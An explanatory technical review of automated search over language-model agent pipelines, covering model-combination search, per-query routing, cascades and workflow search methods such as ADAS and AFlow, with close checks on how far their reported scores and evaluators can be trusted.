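# Automated search over models and workflows for AI agent pipelines, and how far its feedback can be trusted

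## What is being searched, and against what feedback?

An AI agent pipeline is a program that does a task through several calls to language models, usually with tools such as web search and with checks on the results. Developers have long chosen the parts of a pipeline by hand, running some examples, reading the failures and making adjustments. Automated search does much of this work. It generates variants of the pipeline, scores each on a set of tasks and keeps the one that scores best. Whether a higher score means the pipeline has improved depends on what the search can change and how it scores the variants.

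For example, a pipeline that answers questions such as "Were the directors of these two films born in the same country?" might have three roles, each a job that a model fills. The planner breaks the question into parts. The solver looks up each part with a search tool and drafts an answer. The critic accepts the draft or returns it with an objection.

### What can vary

Even in this small pipeline, the builder has five kinds of decision to make. They choose a model for each of the three roles, and the models can differ. They write each model's prompt, the text that tells it what to do. They design the workflow, which consists of the steps and their order, branches and loops. For example, the critic might review the plan as well as the answer, or two solvers might work in parallel and the critic choose between their drafts. They also write the ordinary code around the models, which controls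 how many search results the solver receives, what happens when the search tool returns an error, and how much text passes from one step to the next. Finally, if they have access to the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, they can train the models.

Everything in that list except the models is called the harness. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) includes in it the prompts, the tool interfaces, the selection of text the model sees, the record of the task's state and the error-recovery logic. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides the ways of improving an agent into changing the model, changing the harness, and changing both. Most work on automated search leaves the model's weights unchanged, so *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Madžar and Mekterović, 2026) restricts its survey to largely frozen models and discusses training only where it borders on that topic.

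*AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (Hua, Karne and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package that searches over model combinations, each of which assigns one model to each role. The number of combinations grows quickly because it is the product of the number of models available for each role, so nine models in two roles give 9 × 9 = 81. Running all 81 on 199 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from more than one article, cost $51.90 in model fees. The same exercise with an answerer and a critic on 200 mathematics problems cost $123.87.

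Those sums are small, but they grow quickly as roles are added. Nine models in five roles give 9⁵ = 59,049 combinations, and testing each on 200 tasks takes about 11.8 million pipeline runs. That would cost roughly $90,000 at the average price per run in the mathematics experiment, and probably more, since a run with five roles normally costs more than one with two. The price per run also depends on the task. Testing nine single-model candidates on 200 multi-turn tool-calling tasks cost $84.80, about six times as much per run as the mathematics experiment.

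This count assumes fixed prompts. Ten alternative prompts for each of the five roles would multiply it by 100,000, and the space of possible code is unbounded. Madžar and Mekterović describe a series of search spaces from a single prompt up to arbitrary programs, where each level allows designs that the one below cannot express and is harder to search. Search budgets also shrink as the spaces grow. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) reports that harness search gets far fewer steps than prompt search, because every step requires running a full agent. Testing every design is therefore rare, and most methods use an algorithm to choose a small sample to test.

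### The search loop

Under the different algorithms lies the same loop of four steps.

1. A proposer, which may be a statistical algorithm or a language model, suggests a candidate: one complete variant of the pipeline.
2. The search program runs the candidate on a set of tasks.
3. An evaluator turns the results into a score, a comment or both.
4. The search program keeps the candidate or discards it, and the loop starts again.

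Suppose the records of the film questions show that the solver often stops after one search. The proposer adds a line to the solver's prompt telling it to search for each person separately. The new pipeline gets 128 of 200 questions right, up from 121, so it replaces the old one.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, state the loop formally for harnesses. Let R(i, j) be 1 if run j on task i solves the task and 0 if it fails. With n tasks and m runs of each, the score of a harness h is the average

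score(h) = (1 / nm) · Σᵢ Σⱼ R(i, j).

A language model reads a summary of the earlier harnesses, their runs and their outcomes, and writes the next harness. After a fixed number of rounds, the search returns the harness with the highest score. Rejected harnesses can no longer be returned, but they stay in the store as evidence for the model. The goal is to find the harness with the highest expected success over all tasks of the kind, but the score is an average over only the few tasks and runs that the budget allowed. Wang and colleagues used one run per task and five rounds in their experiments on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 tasks in a computer terminal.

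When the critic in the film pipeline returns a draft, the solver tries again, and this loop changes only the answer to one question. The search loop changes the pipeline itself, which affects every later question. It runs at design time, before anyone puts the pipeline to use, and its evaluator normally has the correct answers to its tasks, whereas a critic checking a live question usually does not. *MemoHarness* (2026) describes the optimisation of prompts, workflows and harness code as happening mainly before deployment, but is an exception because it also adapts the harness to individual cases at run time.

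### Kinds of feedback

A search improves whatever its evaluator measures, errors included. The evaluators in use fail in different ways.

An exact checker compares the output with a stored answer or inspects the state the run left behind. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the checker looks for the reservation in the database. Such checks are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can reject correct work in an unexpected form. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench, where the grader marked "96.12" wrong because the stored answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after repairs to the grading and the tasks and a switch to a less restrictive harness, so grading errors explain only part of the gain. A checker that looks only at the final answer also passes lucky guesses.

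For software, the usual evaluator is a test suite, a set of small programs that run the new code and check whether it behaves as it should. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which models modify real software projects, and estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests fail correct code because they require details missing from the task description, while others check too little and pass half-finished code.

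Passing tests is also a lower bar than acceptance by the software's maintainers. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review 296 AI-written patches to three projects. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The maintainers' reasons included bugs, damage to other code and poor code quality.

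Human labels are noisy too. In the same study, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing where any patch came from, and accepted only 68% of them. The estimate of one half already allows for this noise. Human review is also slow and expensive, so it is hard to use on every candidate in a search.

When the output is free text, such as a reply to an angry customer, the evaluator is often a judge, a language model that scores the output, typically against written criteria. A judge can assess tone or completeness, which string comparison cannot. But according to Anthropic, a judge's verdicts vary from one run to the next, cost more than checks written in code, and need calibration against human experts. If the criteria omit a requirement, the judge may not measure it.

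Unlike a score, a written critique can identify the cause of a failure. "The plan had no step for finding the second director's birthplace" is far more useful to a proposer than a score of 0. But Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* that critiques can drift, contain invented explanations or fit a few anecdotal runs too closely. The strongest systems they surveyed use critiques to suggest changes and a metric or checker to decide which changes to keep.

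Cost and latency, the time a run takes, are easy to measure exactly and carry no information about quality. A pipeline that returns a blank page at once is excellent on both. Searches therefore combine them with a quality score. Hua and colleagues write the objective for a model combination c as

J(c) = performance(c) − λ₁ · cost(c) − λ₂ · latency(c),

where the builder sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂. If one cent per task counts as much as one percentage point of accuracy, and latency is ignored, a pipeline with 74% accuracy at three cents (J = 71) loses to one with 72% at half a cent (J = 71.5). A builder who would rather not fix the weights in advance can ask for the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on one measure without doing worse on another.

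The same pipeline can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so even with a flawless evaluator, someone has to decide how to score repeated runs. Anthropic distinguishes the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds from the chance that all k do. For a pipeline that succeeds 75% of the time, the first is about 98% over three independent attempts and the second is about 42%. A search that maximises the first measure may well select a different candidate from one that maximises the second.

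### Selection tasks and held-out tasks

The selection set is the group of tasks whose scores decide which candidate survives. A held-out set is a group of tasks that play no part in proposing or choosing candidates. Both are needed because a candidate can win by suiting the particular tasks in the selection set, and you can't tell from its selection score whether it did. If a search raises accuracy from 60% to 70% on the selection set but from 60% to only 64% on the held-out set, the selection score overstates the gain by six percentage points.

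Many published figures do not allow that subtraction. In Hua and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, the best pair reached 74.27%, but this is a selection-set figure, the highest of 81 scores on the same 199 questions. Wang and colleagues object that earlier studies of harness search used test cases from the same benchmarks on which they reported their results. To test generalisation, they searched on some of the terminal tasks and evaluated the resulting harnesses on others. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) goes further by testing on held-out tasks from each benchmark in the search and on five more benchmarks that its first stage never used. The earlier studies it reviews found that gains shrank markedly or vanished on new tasks.

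A held-out set also becomes less reliable with reuse, because a builder who checks the held-out score, revises the pipeline and checks again has begun to select pipelines based on that score.

### Where the methods came from

Automated search over designs is older than language models. Algorithm configuration automated the tuning of a program's settings, and AutoML (automated machine learning) extended the idea to the choice of learning algorithm. Hyperband, one of the best-known AutoML methods, gives many configurations a little computing time and stops the poor ones early. Madžar and Mekterović trace agent search to neural architecture search, a neighbouring field that looks for good network designs. It has three parts: a space of designs, a strategy for exploring it and a way to estimate performance. Pipelines fit that scheme, but Hua and colleagues point out that a pipeline can't be scored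 until it finishes a task, whereas a network's progress can be measured during training.

DSPy, a programming library that Khattab and colleagues introduced in 2023, extended automated search to pipelines of language models. The builder writes the pipeline as a set of modules and supplies a metric. DSPy then runs the pipeline on examples and adds runs that score well to the prompts as worked demonstrations. It leaves the workflow unchanged. Later methods search over the workflow too. *HarnessFlow* (2026), which searches over whole harnesses, describes the work leading up to it as moving from prompts to structure and then to code.

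*Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) sorts 26 such methods by whether they can change the workflow or only the contents of its steps, and by whether they learn from numerical or written feedback.

| | Written feedback | Numerical signals |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed structure | 6 methods, among them TextGrad | 7 methods, among them DSPy |
| Flexible structure | 5 methods, among them AFlow | 8 methods, among them GPTSwarm |

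A search over model combinations belongs with DSPy, in the cell for fixed structure and numerical feedback. The feedback column is less clear-cut than it looks. Lee and colleagues place AFlow, which searches over workflows as code, under written feedback, while Yue and colleagues list its feedback as the task score. Both are defensible because a language model writes each new workflow and the score measures how well it did. It is more informative to ask separately what guides each proposal and what determines whether it is kept.

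In their survey, Yue and colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM Research start with a different question: when does a workflow's structure become fixed? They distinguish between the workflow template, the run-specific graph and the execution trace. The template is the reusable design. The graph is the structure that one run uses, and the trace records every action, result and cost in that run. In the film pipeline, the template contains the critic and its option to send a draft back. On an easy question, the critic accepts the first draft, so that run's graph has no second pass through the solver. The trace records the search queries, the pages they returned and the cost.

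Yue and colleagues call a method static if it fixes the workflow template before deployment, and dynamic if it selects, generates or edits some of the structure for the particular run. A static method can still have loops and branches. An instruction to retry once if a search fails is static, because the designer wrote it in advance, while adding a new critic after seeing the failure is dynamic. A higher score may come from a better template or from more computation, as when the traces show that the critic now sends back every draft three times. Yue and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish the workflow, its variation between runs and its cost along with the final accuracy.

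## Which model should do which job?

If each of a pipeline's H roles can use any model from a list M, there are |M|^H possible combinations. Each is written c = (m₁, …, m_H), where mᵢ is the model in role i. The builder wants the combination with the highest J(c), which is performance minus weighted cost and latency, all measured on complete runs of the pipeline.

The solver works from the planner's output, so the value of a planner depends on which solver it is paired with, and the best model for each role taken alone may not make the best pair. If each model added a fixed amount to the result in each role, regardless of its partner, a builder with nine models and two roles could find the best pair in 17 tests instead of 81 by varying the planner while keeping the solver fixed, then varying the solver.

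### The strongest model as one of the worst planners

Hua and colleagues tested all 81 planner-solver pairs of nine models on HotpotQA. The planner receives the question and is supposed to pass it to the solver, which has the search tools. Four of the 81 results show the problem.

| Planner | Ministral 3 8B as solver | Claude Opus 4.6 as solver |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 64.89% | 74.27% |
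| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.96% | 31.71% |

Ministral is a small, cheap model. It scored 36.87% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that one model answers alone, while Opus scored 74.75%. Yet the pair with Ministral as planner and Opus as solver was the best of the 81, and the nine pairs with Opus as planner all finished between 71st and 81st. As planner, Opus tended to answer the question from memory, so the solver never got to search. The logs for seven of those nine pairs contain a note that the solver was never called. The costs are consistent with this, since all nine pairs cost $2.02 or $2.03 even though the solvers' prices differ enormously.

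The search changed only the models. It could replace a planner that skipped the solver, but it couldn't prompt Opus to delegate. A builder might well try that prompt change first.

It is also unclear how badly Opus does as a planner. In a March 2026 blog post, DAPLab, a Columbia University lab working on AgentOpt, reported about 73% for Opus in both roles, against 74.8% for the winning pair. A two-point gap on 199 questions could easily be chance, but the later 43-point gap could not. Some details in the post fit the later, lower figure better: it describes Opus bypassing the search tools, and it reports only 34.41% for combinations that GPT-4.1 guessed would do well, apparently with Opus as planner. The cost fits the higher figure better. Opus in both roles cost $2.71 in the post, close to the $2.64 that Hua and colleagues report for Ministral with Opus as solver, which suggests that the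 solver did run in the earlier experiment. The pipeline may have changed between the two experiments. Both accounts put the small planner first, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

The 74.27% score also doesn't fit the stated scoring method. Hua and colleagues say they measured exact matches on 199 questions, which would make every score a multiple of 1/199. The nearest possible scores are 73.87% (147 correct) and 74.37% (148 correct). Missing questions don't explain the mismatch, because the 16,168 recorded runs average 199.6 per pair. Partial credit would explain it, so the score is probably looser than exact match.

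Missing runs do matter on MathQA, the mathematics benchmark, where one model answers and another criticises. The nine pairs with Opus as answerer took the top nine places, with scores from 95.95% to 98.84%, so the choice of critic hardly mattered. But 81 pairs on 200 problems should produce 16,200 runs, and the total is 14,961. The winning 98.84% fits 170 correct answers out of 172. If the 28 missing problems counted as failures, the winner would fall to 85%, behind Claude Haiku 4.5 with Qwen3 32B as critic, whose 94.5% fits 189 out of the full 200. The missing runs should count as failures if the models ran out of time on hard problems, but not if network errors caused them.

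The differences in cost are larger and less fragile. On BFCL, the benchmark of multi-turn tool calls, Opus, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3 Next 80B all scored 70% but cost $60.13, $3.85 and $1.90 respectively. On HotpotQA, Qwen3 Next 80B as planner with gpt-oss-120b as solver scored 71.83% for $0.13, 2.4 points below the winner at a twentieth of the cost. The winner costs about 1.26 cents more per question, so the cheaper pair has the higher J if the builder would give up more than about two percentage points to save a cent per question.

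### Finding a good combination without testing them all

Hua and colleagues compared AgentOpt's ten search algorithms by running each search with 50 random seeds. UCB-E (upper confidence bound exploration) was the most effective on the larger search spaces. In a grid with a row for each combination and a column for each question, exhaustive search fills every cell, whereas UCB-E fills only a set fraction of them.

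1. Run every combination on a first batch of questions.
2. Give each combination the index (mean score so far) + √(a/n), where n is the number of questions it has tried and a controls how much the search favours combinations it knows little about.
3. Run the combination with the highest index on another batch of questions and update its mean.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out, then return the combination with the highest mean.

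With a = 1, a combination with a mean of 0.70 after 20 questions has an index of 0.70 + √(1/20) = 0.92. A second combination with a mean of 0.60 after 5 questions has an index of 0.60 + √(1/5) = 1.05, so the search tries it next, although its mean is lower. If the second combination then gets two of its next five questions right, its mean drops to 0.50 and its index to 0.82, and the search returns to the first. The search therefore stops testing a poor combination after a few questions and keeps testing a promising one.

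Arm elimination, the package's default, works in rounds. It runs all the combinations on a small batch and computes a confidence interval for each one's accuracy. It then drops every combination whose upper limit is below another's lower limit, and runs the rest on a larger batch. DAPLab's example is a combination with 40% accuracy after 20 questions when another has 75%. With ordinary 95% intervals, the weaker one would not be dropped in that round, because its interval reaches up to 61% and the other's reaches down to 56%. At the same rates after 40 questions, the intervals would no longer overlap, and the weaker combination would be dropped.

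The table gives the average accuracy of the combination that each method chose, with the cost of the search.

| Method | HotpotQA | MathQA | GPQA Diamond | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 74.27%, $51.90 | 98.84%, $123.87 | 74.75%, $4.71 | 70.00%, $84.80 |
| UCB-E, 20% of the grid | 73.54%, $12.49 | 98.37%, $35.18 | 73.87%, $1.79 | 69.90%, $26.14 |
| Arm elimination | 73.19%, $16.92 | 98.83%, $51.86 | 74.10%, $3.57 | 69.37%, $74.39 |
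| Hill climbing | 73.13%, $19.39 | 98.76%, $54.22 | 74.55%, $4.03 | 70.00%, $72.12 |
| Random search | 72.25%, $13.37 | 98.17%, $31.77 | 68.57%, $1.73 | 67.13%, $31.39 |
| A language model's guess | 34.13%, $1.84 | 95.82%, $5.61 | 74.75%, $2.47 | 44.03%, $3.39 |

UCB-E saved between 62% and 76% of the dollar cost of exhaustive search, though Hua and colleagues describe this as a saving in evaluations. The number of evaluations fell by 80%, because the search had a 20% budget. The dollar saving was smaller because the search uses more of its runs on promising combinations, which often contain expensive models.

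Random search is more competitive than that headline saving suggests. On HotpotQA it came within 1.3 points of UCB-E at a similar cost, because several of the 81 pairs are nearly as good as the best. It did much worse on GPQA Diamond, where its budget covered only three of the nine models and it often missed the good ones. Arm elimination saved just 12% on BFCL because it couldn't separate three models that tie at 70%, so it kept paying to test all three, including Opus.

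Hill climbing starts from a random combination, changes one role at a time and keeps any change that helps. On HotpotQA it found the best pair in only 52% of searches. Hua and colleagues attribute the failures to local optima, combinations that no single permitted change improves. But in their table of 81 scores, only the best pair is a local optimum if a step can swap in any of the nine models. The other searches probably got stuck because of how the models were ordered. DAPLab explains that hill climbing typically orders models by capability or cost and tries nearby ones, so a path from Opus to Ministral as planner may have to pass through several bad choices.

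Asking a language model to pick the combination from descriptions of the models worked on GPQA Diamond, where the strongest model wins, but failed badly on HotpotQA and BFCL. A description of Opus gives little indication that it will skip the solver. A more elaborate version of UCB-E, which predicts the empty cells of the grid from the filled ones, also gave disappointing results. On HotpotQA, its score fell from 65.29% with a fifth of the grid filled to 59.81% with three tenths filled.

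### Improving one role at a time

These methods evaluate each combination of models as a unit. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, instead try to measure how well the model in each role performs. If that is possible, the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of roles rather than exponentially.

Their method, LLMSelector, takes the roles in turn. For each training question it tries every model in the current role and asks a judge how well that role performed. The judge sees the question, the correct answer, and the inputs and outputs of every role. LLMSelector then computes

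role score = judge's estimate + γ · (1 if the final answer is right, 0 if wrong),

where γ sets the weight of the final result. It picks the highest-scoring model for that question, and the most common pick across all questions becomes the choice for the role. The search ends when a full pass through the roles changes nothing or the budget runs out.

Chen and colleagues prove that this method finds the best combination on the training questions under certain assumptions. The pipeline's overall performance must never get worse when one role does its job better. For any question, the ranking of models in one role must not depend on the models in the others, and a better model in one role must never harm another role's work. They also assume that each question has a single best combination. They acknowledge that the conditions on individual roles do not always hold in practice.

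The advertised gains are 5% to 70% over the best single model used in every role. They are percentage points, measured on the half of each dataset that the search did not use. The two largest, 70 and 56 points, come from synthetic tasks. In one of these, the pipeline must find an entry in a long table and then solve "What is X + (10.9 > 10.11)?" for some number X. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the entry every time but believed that 10.9 was smaller than 10.11, while Gemini 1.5 Pro handled the arithmetic but often picked the wrong entry. No model scored above 30% alone, and the two together scored 100%. On the four established benchmarks, the gains were 5 to 9 points. (Chen and colleagues list one of them as 11, but their own scores of 84% and 75% make it 9.)

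In the synthetic task, a search using only the final score got stuck with GPT-4o mini in both roles, because replacing the model in just one role still gave wrong answers. The judge recognized that Claude had found the right entry even though the final answer was wrong, so the search could keep Claude.

The HotpotQA planner is a hard case for these assumptions. If a "better planner" is a model that is more capable on its own, then Opus is better than Ministral, yet switching to Opus cut accuracy by more than half. Opus took work away from the solver, and the assumptions rule out this kind of harm to another role. If a better planner is one that hands over the question properly, then Ministral is better and the result doesn't contradict the assumptions. A judge would therefore have to treat delegation as part of the planner's job. A judge that rewarded correct statements in the planner's output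 might well score Opus higher, unless γ gave the final answer enough weight to correct this. Nobody appears to have run LLMSelector on this pipeline.

A fixed ranking is unreliable for solvers too, because the order can change with the planner. With Ministral as planner, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the worst of the nine solvers, at 32.42%, while Qwen3 32B reached 55.02%. With gpt-oss-120b as planner, Haiku scored 64.11% and Qwen3 32B 58.80%. These scores are averages, and the assumption concerns individual questions, so the reversal does not strictly refute it. But a builder who chose the solver before the planner could easily have discarded Haiku for a weakness that appears only with some planners.

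### The cheapest combination that is good enough

Many builders already have a pipeline that works, with an expensive model in every role, and want to pay less for it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, turn this into a different optimisation problem. Let c₀ be the existing combination. The search must

minimise cost(c) subject to quality(c) ≥ (1 − ε) · quality(c₀).

In the experiments, ε is 0.01, so the new combination may lose at most 1% of the original quality. The builder no longer has to decide how much a percentage point of accuracy is worth.

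SCOPE saves money by choosing which question to run next as well as which combination. It keeps upper and lower bounds on the cost and quality of every combination, based partly on results from similar combinations, meaning those that differ in only a few roles. It picks the combination that could be cheapest among those that might still meet the quality requirement, and runs it first on the questions whose results are most uncertain. It drops the combination as soon as the bounds show that its quality is too low or that it cannot be cheaper than the best one found so far. On a task of filling gaps in a table, SCOPE needed no more than 40 of the 156 questions to drop 79% of the combinations it considered. On another task, running one unsuitable combination on all 500 questions can cost about $12.

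The SCOPE experiments covered three data-processing pipelines with 23 candidate models. The largest pipeline had five roles and 6.4 million possible model combinations. On separate test questions, the combinations that SCOPE chose cost 2% to 5% as much as using GPT-5.2 for every role, and their quality was higher. For the pipeline that turns questions into database queries, the cost fell from 2.35 cents per question to 0.08 cents. At that rate, the savings would cover the search's $30 budget after about 1,300 questions.

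The savings are less surprising given how weak the baseline was. On the table-filling test, GPT-5.2 in every role scored 0.74, while the cheaper combinations found by search methods all scored between 0.87 and 0.90. The most expensive model was a poor fit for that pipeline, and a low quality requirement is easy to meet cheaply. On the data-transformation test, random search found a combination with a quality of 0.51, compared with 0.39 for SCOPE, at about twice SCOPE's cost. SCOPE gives no credit for quality above the requirement, so a builder who would pay a little more for a much better result needs a different objective.

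Huang and colleagues also prove that SCOPE's choice meets the requirement with high probability. The guarantee covers the questions used in the search, so the test results are better evidence for new questions. It also depends on assumptions about noise and about how similarly neighbouring combinations behave, and the experimenters tune some of its constants. Huang and colleagues say that LLMSelector's assumption rarely holds in practice, and LLMSelector did badly in their comparison. But they had removed its judge, and it was never designed to reduce cost, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the assumption is true.

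### Choosing a model for each query

All of these methods fix one combination for every future task. A router chooses a model for each query as it arrives, in the hope that a cheap one can handle the easy queries. As *The Routing Plateau* (2026) explains, most routers consist of a predictor, which estimates each model's chance of answering correctly, and a selector, which picks the model with the best estimate. When money matters, the selector typically maximises

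predicted accuracy − λ · predicted cost.

Suppose a cheap model costs 0.1 cents per answer and a strong one costs 2 cents, and the builder counts one cent as four percentage points. On a moderately hard query, the cheap model has a 70% chance of answering correctly and the strong one has an 80% chance. Subtracting the cost gives values of 69.6 and 72, so the query goes to the strong model. On a very hard query, the chances are 5% and 12% and the values are 4.6 and 4, so the query goes to the cheap model. The rule is working as designed, since the strong model would probably fail too, but it means the hardest questions may go to the weakest model, which users probably don't expect.

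*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect across several datasets and identifies another. Long answers cost more, so the same rule favours sending queries with short answers to the strong model, even though queries with long answers tend to be harder. A router can therefore look efficient without recognising which queries are hard. In the paper's data, sending the fifth of queries with the shortest answers to the strong model gave accuracy only 1.6 points lower than sending the hardest fifth, at 1.5% of the price.

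The baseline for commercial routers was a random choice between two good models. Gemini 3.7 Flash was 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less. If an Opus answer costs 10 cents, a Flash answer costs 0.4 cents. For 1,000 queries, Opus alone costs $100. Sending a random 200 to Opus and the rest to Flash costs 200 × $0.10 + 800 × $0.004 = $23.20, and the expected loss of accuracy is 0.8 × 1.6, or about 1.3 points. A router is worth having only if it is more accurate than this random split at the same price.

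None of the six commercial routers beat the random mixture in any of 14 settings. At equal cost, their accuracy was 1.0 to 10.5 points lower, although the smallest gap was within the margin of error. The study comes from Fastino Labs, a company whose own experimental router also did no better than chance. With two well-chosen models, there was little left to gain from routing, and even a router that knew the true difficulty of every query gained at most one point from having more than two models. The tests used single-turn benchmark questions in English, so results on real traffic may differ.

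*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat more positive results. It compared routers with GPT-5, the best single model in its set of 13. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate, or up to 31.7% cheaper at the same accuracy. These are best-case figures because they use each router's most favourable setting on the test data. Beating GPT-5 is also a different test from beating a random mixture of models, which can itself be much cheaper than the best single model. The commercial router OpenRouter, which draws on its own set of models, scored 24.7% below GPT-5.

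Earlier results also varied with the test. RouteLLM, a 2024 router trained on human preferences between a strong and a weak model, reportedly cut costs by a factor of more than two. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives the reported factor as about 3.66 on a conversation benchmark, but only 1.49 on school mathematics and 1.41 on exam questions.

In principle, routing could achieve much larger gains. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates that a router with perfect hindsight could match the best model's quality at 85% lower cost, or make 54% fewer errors. Real routers have to choose a model before seeing the answers. Li and colleagues found that two of the leading routers got under a quarter of queries right when at most three of 20 small models could answer them. Better predictors may narrow the gap, but Wang, White and colleagues found that ten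 times more training data did not improve their predictions on unfamiliar kinds of query. They suspect that a query's text gives limited information about its difficulty.

A cascade avoids some of this guesswork by trying the cheap model first, checking its answer, and calling a stronger model only if the answer looks unreliable. Difficult queries incur the cost of both models, but the decision to call the stronger one is based on an actual answer. In the example above, a cascade that passes 200 of 1,000 queries on to Opus costs 1,000 × $0.004 + 200 × $0.10 = $24, plus the cost of checking. If each check costs 2 cents, the total rises to $44, so the check must be cheap as well as accurate. FrugalGPT, a well-known cascade that learns when to trust an answer, failed to match GPT-5's accuracy in tests by Li and colleagues.

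Choosing a model separately for each call in a pipeline brings back the planner problem. A router that looked only at the planner's query would reasonably choose Opus, which is more likely to answer it correctly, but the pipeline would then suffer because the solver never gets to search. Hua and colleagues therefore argue for choosing models for the whole pipeline together, based on the score of the complete run. Switching models partway through a conversation also adds computation, since the new model must process the earlier text again.

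## How can the structure of a workflow be searched?

Choosing models leaves the pipeline's steps unchanged. Searching over the steps themselves is harder because nobody can list all the options. The search also needs to represent workflows in a form that a program can edit, and most methods use graphs or ordinary code.

### Graphs and code

A graph has a node for each model call or tool, and an arrow wherever one step passes its output to another. If the planner, solver and critic of the film pipeline run in that order, there are three possible arrows and therefore 2³ = 8 graphs. With ten steps, there are 45 possible arrows and about 35 trillion graphs. No search can test them all, but every graph has others that differ from it by a single arrow, so an algorithm can gradually learn which arrows help. GPTSwarm, for example, uses reinforcement learning to adjust the connections.

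A simple graph like this has no loops or conditions, so the critic can't return a draft to the solver. The designer would have to add another solver and critic for each permitted retry, and they would run even if the first draft was fine. In code, the whole arrangement takes a few lines:

```
plan = planner(question)
draft = solver(question, plan)
for retry in range(2):
    objection = critic(question, draft)
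    if not objection:
        break
    draft = solver(question, plan, objection)
return draft
```

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) argued for writing workflows as code in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Madžar and Mekterović's later survey has the same title). Ordinary programming languages can express any workflow, language models have been trained extensively to write them, and people can read the result. The drawback is that a program has no orderly set of similar programs to try next. Changing one line may improve the answers, do nothing or crash the program. Failures are also hard to trace. As Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgeFlow*, a run that takes one branch of a condition gives no information about the other.

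*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) also writes workflows as code, but supplies ready-made parts called operators. One operator picks the most consistent of several answers, another reviews and revises a draft, and another writes and runs Python. AFlow fixes the model and its settings, so the search changes only the prompts and the control flow. The operators made little difference on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where AFlow scored 93.5% with them and 93.1% without. When it had no operators, AFlow wrote its own version of the answer-picking one. However, a single call to the model already scored 92.7%, which left little room for improvement.

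### From an archive to a tree

Hu, Lu and Clune's own method is Meta Agent Search, which most later papers call ADAS after the paper's title. It gives a language model, the meta agent, an archive of earlier agents and their scores, starting with some well-known human designs. The meta agent describes a new idea, writes it as code and reviews it twice for novelty. The search program tests the new agent on validation tasks, which serve as the selection set, and the meta agent gets up to five chances to fix any errors. The agent joins the archive even if it scores badly, because a weak design may contain an idea that is useful later. In a search on visual puzzles, the best agent combined ideas about feedback that had appeared in iterations 5, 11 and 12.

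With GPT-3.5 running the agents, ADAS scored 53.4% on held-out mathematics questions, against 39.0% for the best human design. On reading comprehension it scored 79.4 against 65.8. The leads in science and general knowledge were under four points and within the margin of error. The result on visual puzzles is less reliable because Hu and colleagues ran every discovered agent on the 60 test puzzles and reported only the three that scored best on them.

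ADAS did badly in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where its workflows averaged 67.2% on the test sets of six benchmarks and a single call to the same model averaged 72.8%. Zhang and colleagues blame the archive, which presents every earlier workflow in full, so the meta agent has to work out what made the good ones work. It is unclear how badly ADAS does, though, because they measured 53.4% on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, while Ma and colleagues report 77.1% with the same model.

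AFlow replaces the archive with a tree. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm best known from game-playing programs, which spends most of its effort on promising branches but keeps trying others. Each node in AFlow's tree is a complete workflow, and each branch is one edit. Zhang and colleagues published the log of a search on competition mathematics, and its early rounds provide a worked example. Three of the workflows had these validation scores:

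- the starting workflow, a plain model call: 48.7%
- the same with a step that writes and runs Python: 52.4%
- the second workflow with an answer-picking step added: 52.8%

A round that starts from these three goes as follows.

1. Select. The program draws one of the n eligible workflows at random. If sᵢ is the score of workflow i and s_max is the best score, its probability is P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max)). With λ = 0.2, α = 0.4 and scores in percentage points, the chances are 14%, 40% and 45%. Suppose it draws the third.
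2. Expand. A language model reads that workflow, the earlier edits to it, whether they helped, and a log of its mistakes. It then makes one edit. In the published log, it added a detailed step-by-step solution to the answers that the last step compares.
3. Run. The program tests the new workflow five times on the validation problems. It scored 55.1%, which fits 328 correct answers in 595 attempts.
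4. Record. The program adds the workflow to the tree and notes the successful edit under its parent. The model will see that note if the search returns to the parent.

The selection rule is sensitive to easily overlooked details. If the program wrote the scores as fractions, such as 0.528, each of the three workflows would have about a one-third chance of being selected, and the scores would hardly matter. The paper's appendix swaps the values of λ and α, which would raise the starting workflow's chance from 14% to 25%.

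The 55.1% workflow was the best in the log. The gain seems to be real, since AFlow scored 56.2% on the mathematics test set, compared with 48.6% for a direct call. But individual scores in the log are unreliable. In three separate rounds, the model proposed the same edit to the second workflow, in identical words, and the results scored 52.8%, 52.4% and 47.2%. Noise may not be the only cause, since the code may have differed each time. Still, the 5.5-point spread is nearly as large as the entire search's gain of 6.4 points. The model also repeated the edit despite the record of earlier edits.

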